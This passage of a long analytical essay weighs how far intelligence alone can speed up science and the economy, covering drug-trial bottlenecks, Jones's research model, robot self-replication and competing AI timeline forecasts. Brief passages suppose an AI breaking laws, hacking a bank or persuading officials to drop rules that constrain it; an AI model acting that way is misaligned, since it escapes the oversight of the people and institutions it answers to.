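Complexity is a harder problem, because the body contains thousands of other proteins that a pill might affect. Nobody can calculate all of those effects, so researchers have to give the drug to people and watch what happens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes three phases of trials, which AIAIAI.FYI summarises. Phase 1 tests safety on 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, on up to several hundred patients, and can take two years. Phase 3 compares it with the alternative, on 300 to 3,000 patients, and takes one to four years. Much of that time is spent waiting for biological processes,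 such as skin healing, that faster computers do not speed up.

The trials have to be large to produce enough data. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a company has to test about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. If no case occurs during the trial, even clever analysis of the results won't reveal the harm.

Human constraints, such as regulatory review, also cause delays. In June 2026, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Takeda still could not sell zasocitinib in the United States. By mid-September the FDA had begun its review, with a decision due in March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

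As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. This is only weak evidence that intelligence has low returns in medicine, since even an excellent drug designed in 2022 could still be in trials.

Better drug design could also produce more successful drugs without shortening any trial. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 percent pass all three. If an AI designed drugs so well that every one passed, the same number of candidates would yield roughly 15 times as many successful drugs, but patients would still wait years for the first one.

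Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten trials too, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect an improvement one tenth as large as the typical variation between patients, but only 64 in each group if the improvement is half as large as the variation. His best example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, could have approved in about two.

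But the vaccines were developed under unusually favorable conditions. Governments paid for much of the work, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. A very effective drug can still have rare side effects, so researchers would need thousands of patients to find them even if 64 were enough to prove that the drug works.

### Jones's model of research

Amodei's list doesn't show how much each factor slows research. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to quantify the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In his model, the speed of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are, and how much the least productive tasks hold back the others.

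The parameter θ (theta) measures how much the weakest tasks matter. To find the rate of progress, the model raises the output of each task to the power θ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is below zero, the tasks are complements. The weakest ones pull the average down the most, and a single task with no output stops progress.

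Suppose that AI suddenly makes machines λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. Progress per dollar then rises by a multiple of

[(1 − s) + s × λ^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and s is the share of research spending that goes on machines. The term 1 − s represents the tasks that people do, which stay as they were. The other term represents the machines' tasks, and it shrinks towards zero as the machines improve.

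Jones often uses θ = −1 and s = 1/3, since about two thirds of research spending goes on labour. In that case b is 1/2, and the multiple is

1 / [2/3 + 1/(3√λ)]².

Machines that are ten times as productive speed up research by a factor of 1.68. If they are a hundred times as productive, the factor is 2.04, and if they are infinitely productive, it is only 2.25. In that last case, a laboratory can move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to its people, who then get 1.5 times as much money. The machines' tasks also no longer delay the project, which speeds it up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

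AI can't do everything machines do in research, because a laboratory also needs microscopes, electricity and buildings. If AI took over half of the machines' tasks and became infinitely good at them, while the other half stayed as they are, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

AI can speed up research far more by taking over tasks from people than by getting better at the tasks machines already do. If people keep a fraction h of their present tasks and machines become infinitely good at everything else, research can go at most 1/(2h/3)² times as fast as it does now. If AI takes over 25 percent of the human tasks, h is 0.75 and the limit is 4 times the present speed. If it takes over 90 percent, the limit is 225 times.

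But the figure of 225 holds only if telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely good along with the AI. The last column below gives the same model's result if half of today's machine tasks never improve.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machines become infinitely good | Limit if half of today's machine tasks don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
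| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He counts AI as transformative if it produces a tenfold speed-up. Under his main assumptions, that requires AI to take over at least about half of people's research tasks, and if it takes over only half, the machines have to be almost infinitely productive. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough.

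He expects the limits to vary by field. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, so a superintelligence could speed it up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments. The flood of AI proofs in October 2026 and the lack of an approved AI-discovered drug both fit this pattern, but they don't test the formula, because anyone who knew that drug trials take years could have predicted the same contrast.

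Even the smallest multiple in the table would matter a lot if it lasted. US productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year, sustained for 150 years, multiplies living standards by about 15. Growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 percent a year, multiplies them by almost 50. Jones thinks the long-run gain would probably be smaller than the initial one, because the evidence suggests that discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates.

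### How strong the bottlenecks are

These limits depend on θ. When AI automates 90 percent of the human tasks and all machines become infinitely good, the limit is 58 if θ is −2, 225 if θ is −1, and 3,375 if θ is −0.5. If θ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

Jones takes his value of θ from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how research results varied with the inputs. They concluded that θ is below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

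The study covers an impressive number of fields, but the inputs that varied were people. It is good evidence that a weak colleague drags down a strong one. We can't be sure that the same estimate applies to a project where the price of reasoning falls by a factor of a million while the experiments stay the same.

Jones also points to machines that are already vastly better than people at important tasks. His computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. He thinks this strongly suggests a low θ. But regressions might be only a small part of economic research. If θ were zero and regressions made up 1 percent of research, making them a million times faster would speed up economics by just 15 percent. So his example is consistent with either strong bottlenecks or regressions being a small part of economics.

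Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a program speeds up when only some of its steps get faster, gives exactly θ = −1. Scientists, unlike a program, can sometimes drop a step. If cells in a dish predicted a drug's side effects well enough, nobody would need to test the drug on mice, and the speed of mouse experiments would no longer matter. θ = −1 may therefore describe a field well over a few years, but the tasks themselves may change over a few decades.

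New tools can also add tasks for people. In a published response to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computers greatly improved some of the work in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

The model is probably too optimistic in one respect, because it measures progress per dollar and assumes that a laboratory can speed up a slow task by spending more on it. Extra money can pay for more trials at once, but it can't shorten a four-year trial to one year.

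### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence part and a physical part, which includes anything that acts on the world, such as an arm, an excavator or a teacher in a classroom. Intelligence makes those things work better, but once an excavator digs as efficiently as its engine allows, a cleverer operator can't make it dig more. They call this intelligence saturation.

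Their formula for total output has the same form as Jones's average. If the two parts count equally, output is

Y = [½P^θ + ½I^θ]^(1/θ),

where P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input, and θ again measures how badly a shortage of one holds back the other. Suppose P stays fixed at 1. The table shows what happens to output as intelligence grows, first when the two inputs are complements and then when intelligence can partly replace physical input.

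| Intelligence input | Output if θ = −1 | Output if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

When the inputs are complements, the first doubling of intelligence raises output by a third, and all later doublings together raise it by only another half. When they are substitutes, output keeps growing as intelligence increases. People who expect explosive growth and those who expect modest growth could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and disagree only about θ, which determines how easily the inputs substitute for each other.

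Kording and Marinescu take their value from an estimate of how easily factories can replace workers with equipment. The estimate implies that the inputs are complements, but it isn't based on observations of AI being added to an economy.

They also cite evidence that intelligence already brings diminishing returns, but much of it is weak, including the Swedish wage plateau and Terman's study of gifted children. They also cite findings that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 percent a year as the number of researchers grows. This shows that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but cleverer researchers might bring better returns, and productivity may have fallen because the easiest discoveries came first, not because physical inputs were lacking.

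The information technology boom is better evidence. Computing became enormously cheaper, yet even at the boom's peak in the 1990s and 2000s, it added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. The comparison with a more general AI is loose, because computers in those years could not decide what to do with the information they processed.

The limit of 2 in the table also depends on keeping physical input fixed. In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers whose desk jobs AI takes over move into physical work, so physical output rises even without new machines. Investment raises it further. The capital that American businesses use grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. An economy saturated with intelligence would keep growing, but only roughly as fast as it could add workers and equipment.

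### Simulations and better experiments

Many people who expect faster progress accept that research needs physical inputs but think that enough intelligence can greatly reduce how much it needs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think simulations could replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and biochemistry, and that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful of the remaining experiments.

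Simulations work best where scientists already know the rules. A computer can predict how a molecule binds to TYK2 because the physics is well understood, but it can't simulate a side effect that works through a process nobody has discovered. Researchers would first have to find that process by experiment. Choosing experiments better is more widely useful, and it is how an AI could need only three rounds of experiments where people need ten.

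MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require roughly 1,000 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise this to 10,000 times. Even their conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold, which they consider easily enough to meet the higher requirement.

Their allowance assumes that more thinking can make up for a bottleneck, but in Jones's model with θ at −1, a bottleneck limits how fast progress can go. If people still do half of their research tasks themselves, progress can be at most nine times as fast, whether research effort grows ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold. Either view could be right about a particular field, depending on whether thinking can replace the slow tasks or only prepare for them.

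MacAskill and Moorhouse also disagree with Jones about how to add up progress across fields. They say overall progress depends on the average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. If one of two equally important fields speeds up 20-fold while the other stays the same, the ordinary average speed-up is 10.5, but with θ at −1 it is 1.9. The ordinary average is reasonable for counting discoveries but poor for measuring how much longer people live, because a cure for heart disease does little for someone who then dies of cancer.

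Some LessWrong commenters on Amodei's essay thought he had accepted the bottlenecks too readily. One asked how anyone could be confident that they couldn't be sped up, when AI might think about them far more than our whole civilisation has thought about any subject. Another suggested that robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people can. This seems plausible for work such as moving samples between machines, but robots would save little time in an experiment that consists mostly of waiting for cells to grow.

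### Robots that build robots

If AI could build robots that built more robots, physical input would no longer grow slowly. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar consider how quickly this could happen. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then automated factories copy themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

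Living things show that rapid copying is physically possible. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argued that machines might copy themselves even faster, since evolution may not have produced the fastest possible design. But bacteria multiply quickly because the liquid around them contains nearly everything they need. A robot needs steel, motors and computer chips, and somebody has to build the mines and factories that supply them.

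In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an automated economy could grow without relying on future technology. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings in each industry. Binder replaced the human workers in this network with robots and computer chips, and calculated how fast the network could grow if all its output went into copying itself.

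He found that the network would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because a new factory is useless without workers. There would be more reason to reinvest the output of a network that could manufacture its own workers. Reinvesting only half of that output would still double the network every 20 months.

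The calculation starts with an AI that can do any remote job and can therefore also control a robot. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour pays for itself in labour savings after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder answers several objections about bottlenecks:

- If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.
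- Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double in about two years.
- Governments could ban the robots, but any country that allowed them would become vastly richer, so he expects that some country would.

The first answer works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less well for tasks that only a few thousand specialists can do. The third is plausible, but regulation sometimes holds back profitable technologies. Amodei's example is nuclear power, which he says works well but has had much less impact than it could have because of rules and misplaced fears. Some countries built many reactors anyway, and those that refused did not fall far behind. A country that refused to allow an economy that doubles every year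 would fall behind much faster, so the pressure to allow it would be stronger.

Binder's result describes an economy that is already automated. When automation begins, robots and the machine tools for building them would be scarce. He expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

Denain and Rivière (2026) study this early period in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it started from such a tiny base. Production of robotic arms, an older product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

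They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. American production in the Second World War offers some guidance. Output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, up from 1.25-fold a year before it. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build almost from nothing, even with huge government spending.

Factory construction and the supply of reducers limit how fast humanoid robot production can grow. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Even if every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that output of 1.5 to 3 million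 humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would change little at first. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, replacing a billion workers would take 25 years at that rate, but only about five if production doubled every year. So the doubling time matters much more than the number of robots made in the first year.

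Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the factories and that robots don't help to build robots. A superintelligent manager might find a design that needs fewer reducers or a faster way to make them, so their estimate may be too low if such a manager exists. Their estimate covers the slow start and Binder's covers the growth that could follow, so the two are compatible.

More factories would remove only some of Amodei's limits. An economy 20 times as large could run 20 times as many drug trials and build a much bigger particle accelerator. But each patient in those trials would still take just as long to recover, and a regulator with the same staff would have 20 times as many applications to read.

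### Output and conflict

These models measure how much an economy or a laboratory produces, so they are little help in predicting who would win a fight. Binder connects production to fighting through weapons. If an automated economy doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival has four times its rival's production. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country with a fifth of world output would match everyone else after two doublings if their output stayed constant.

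A country that produces four times as much as its rival is not guaranteed to defeat it. A rival with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer country, and a rival that sees the lead growing can copy the technology, form an alliance or attack early. The models include none of these responses.

An attacker may also need very little output. Breaking into a bank's computers or talking an official into a bad decision requires no new factories, so an AI could be dangerous even in an economy where intelligence had stopped adding much to production. For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing about computer security from a low value of θ in drug research.

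The limits that people impose also constrain an AI less in a conflict. Amodei includes laws and customs among his five factors because he is describing an AI that respects them. An AI willing to break the law would not have to wait for FDA approval, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. A factory that takes at least six months to build is also hard to hide.

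## How the belief moves estimates of when AI transforms the world

Waiting for factories and officials takes up part of any forecast of when AI will transform the world. The forecast splits into two parts:

date of transformation = capability date + lag.

The capability date is when somebody first builds an AI that could do the work needed to transform the world. The lag is how long the transformation then takes, as companies turn the AI into products, customers and officials decide whether to trust it, and builders put up factories and power stations. Someone who predicts "AI by 2030" could mean the capability date or the end of the lag, so two people can make the same prediction and disagree by decades about when daily life will change.

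### How high returns shorten the wait

If returns to intelligence are high, a less capable AI is enough to transform the world. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year. One forecaster thinks a system 8 times as capable as today's could transform the economy, and another thinks it would have to be 64 times as capable. AI would reach the first level in three years and the second in six, so the eightfold difference in required capability moves the date by only three years. If AI improved faster, the difference in dates would be smaller.

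High returns may also bring the capability date closer, because greater intelligence probably speeds up AI research more than it speeds up most work. Researchers work on computers, with little regulation, and often wait days for an experiment where a drug company waits years. Suppose the necessary AI is ten years away at the usual pace of research. If AI permanently doubles the pace, the wait falls to five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the wait is only about two years and two months.

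The lag can shrink too, because a capable AI can help companies adopt it. Companies that bought computers also had to hire people to install and protect them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander suggests that an AI could do all that work itself and plan the staff's training. Better AI may also arrive while the world is still adjusting to the first version. Suppose that in 2030 the world needs 20 more years to adjust, and that in 2034 a new AI triples the pace. The remaining 16 years of adjustment then take a little over five, and the process ends in 2039 instead of 2050.

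### Two forecasters who agree about capability

Imagine two forecasters who both expect an AI in 2030 that can do any job done at a computer. Both would call the world transformed once machines do most of its work. They disagree only about how long each step from that AI to a transformed world will take.

| Step after 2030 | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build reliable products | 1 year | 4 years |
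| Customers and regulators accept them | 2 years | 10 years |
| Firms reorganise and build the equipment | 4 years | 16 years |
| Date of transformation | 2037 | 2060 |

The first forecaster thinks a clever enough AI can find faults in a product before customers do, assemble the evidence a regulator wants, and tell builders how to work faster. The second thinks that hospitals and ministries learn mostly by making their own mistakes, and that this takes time.

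If both of them moved the capability date to 2028 after seeing an impressive new model, they would expect the transformation in 2035 and 2058, still 23 years apart. To bring their forecasts closer, they would need evidence about the steps, such as evidence that the steps can overlap. If all three ran at once, the lag would be only as long as the longest step, and the forecasts would be 2034 and 2046.

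### *AI 2027* and the capability date

The best-known forecast of an early date is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence within one year, 2027. This was faster than Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought most likely. Later in 2025, three of them (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) and their critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It gives the three forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Between the scenario's release and the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

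Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Progress was still slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, however. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

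The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. People who expect low returns to intelligence often expect such slowdowns, so some of their disagreement with these dates may be about politics.

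The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that share is a speed-up of about 1.7-fold (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

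Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4-fold if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

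Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks less of the speedup comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

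Tadepalli also distrusts researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them as much as 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade and estimated that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team to keep the newest AI. By the same calculation, this implies that AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. If the effects of AI and extra computing power simply multiply, the combined speed-up is about 1.4, which is well below METR's main estimate but equal to its estimate that includes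 other companies.

His other objection is that high returns on cognitive reinvestment don't guarantee high returns in a field like biology. An AI could surpass every human AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to surpass the best biologists or diplomats. Sceptics expect progress to stall at that point, which METR did not study, so the objection would hold even if METR's main estimate were exactly right.

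Someone can expect superintelligence soon and still doubt how much intelligence can achieve by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel also thinks that power comes mostly from authority and trust.

A person can also expect a late transformation while thinking that the returns to intelligence are high. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, debated whether AI able to replace human workers was about three years or three decades away. Erdil argued for the later date, but he has also argued that economic growth could become explosive once such AI exists. He therefore expects a late transformation mainly because he expects the AI itself to arrive late.

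### Alexander's gaps

Alexander estimates the capability date and several kinds of lag separately. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The later rows of the table give times measured from the year AGI arrives.

| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | No figure |
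| AI is clearly smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Within 1 year | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

In the last row, Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is less than two years and a 25 percent chance that it is more than fifty. This wide range comes partly from uncertainty about how fast AI will improve and partly from uncertainty about how much any mind could speed up invention. The estimate excludes time spent getting permission, because he assumes that the AI controls its own laboratories and factories.

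He thinks the gap might be long because inventors usually need experience with one generation of technology before they can create the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, nobody can get through a hundred in a year, however clever they are. But he also notes that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC, so the pace can rise a great deal. That rise took six thousand years and billions of extra people, though, so it is weak evidence that the pace could rise as much again within a decade.

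Adding Alexander's medians gives 2044 as the year when AI does half of knowledge work. But in the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s. These are compatible because a small chance of very late dates pushes a median back without changing the most likely outcome. He also expects AI to overtake the top geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. If so, AI much better than the first AGI would be available for most of the lag.

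### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a short lag between capable AI and new technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that AI systems will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and might do so within one. They predict that a century's worth of progress would then follow rapidly.

Their argument relies mainly on how fast the quantity of research could grow. They estimate that AI's research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They think a century of progress would take a thousandfold increase in research effort, which requires only doubling the effort every year for ten years. The thousandfold figure allows for discoveries getting harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work,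 but not for slow experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people and institutions remain slow. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On their view, new weapons and materials could arrive quickly, and laws could take much longer to catch up with them.

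### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four stages and think each has its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through the economy.

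"Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 ways in which organisations use statistics to predict people's behaviour, for example to judge who is likely to commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods, partly for safety. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

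Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can build a fully capable AI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could let them into harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic. If AI needs similar practice in every risky job, much of its slow spread through society has to happen before the capability date, so faster laboratory research would bring that date only a little closer.

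The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. It argues that a more intelligent machine would need less practice. This is a fair point, although a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move. The disagreement is partly about returns to intelligence in learning, meaning how far a better mind can make up for less experience.

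The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, and that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these doctors and legal professionals didn't wait for their employers' approval.

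The group cares most about three adopters: AI laboratories, governments and armies. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can use each one to help build the next almost immediately. AI might persuade officials who rely on its advice to remove rules that slow it down. Military adoption began earlier than the group expected. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and *AI 2027* had not expected such contracts until late 2026.

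The reply is convincing about AI laboratories, which can use AI to speed up their own research without approval from institutions such as hospitals. It is less convincing about most of the economy. For example, a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion may make fewer mistakes, but she still sees roughly the same number of patients.

Bold firms can force cautious ones to follow or go out of business, but how quickly this happens depends on how large an advantage AI gives them. Suppose the bold firms start with 1 percent of a market. If their sales grow 30 percent a year relative to their rivals', they take about 17 years to win half of it, or less than seven if their relative sales double every year instead. So someone who thinks the returns to intelligence are low can accept that bold adopters set the pace and still expect it to be slow.

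### The evidence of late 2026

AI's abilities have grown faster than most people expected. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. In October 2026, the month Todd published his review, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics.

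Businesses changed much less. Only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

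The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The whole economy grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, partly because of investment in AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But building a data centre adds to that figure whether or not the data centre is ever put to good use.

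AI can make the people who use it more productive even when productivity across the economy grows slowly. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI every day got 10 percent more done, output per hour across the economy would rise by 1.6 percent. Spread over four years, that would add 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is easy to miss among the other things that affect productivity.

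For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI's staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on average than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So benchmark scores can be a poor guide to which model is more useful at work, let alone how soon either will change an industry.

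Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, a formal proof language, and reject a thousand bad attempts before anyone sees them, but it can't check a research plan or a merger that way. When their group had AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The three researchers still expect AI to improve quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

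### Why both sides can claim the evidence

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Both camps had more or less predicted this. In a joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could match top humans at nearly everything, and that it might soon reach or exceed expert scores on most existing benchmarks. If two theories both give an observation a 70 percent chance, seeing it is no reason to switch from one to the other.

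Weak AI models wouldn't have resolved the disagreement either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood that view. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI would stop improving. Steady progress also doesn't count against the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting models contain no sudden jumps. The group compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but still too steep to ski down.

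The two sides disagree about whether the lag has started. Someone who expects high returns can say that an AI which fails Epoch's tasks isn't capable enough yet, so we can't infer from modest productivity figures how the world will respond to one that is. Someone who expects low returns can say that an AI able to prove famous theorems is already very intelligent, and that its small effect on business is what we should expect if returns are low. Both use "capable" in a reasonable sense. But if believers in high returns treat every failure to transform the economy as proof that the AI wasn't capable enough, no amount of waiting could refute their belief.

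In 2025 both sides predicted that AI would still not be independently discovering new science in early 2029. That prediction now looks wrong, because in October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. Whether theoretical computer science counts as science is debatable, but few people would have raised that objection beforehand. The result supports earlier capability dates but has little bearing on the lag.

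### What would separate the two views

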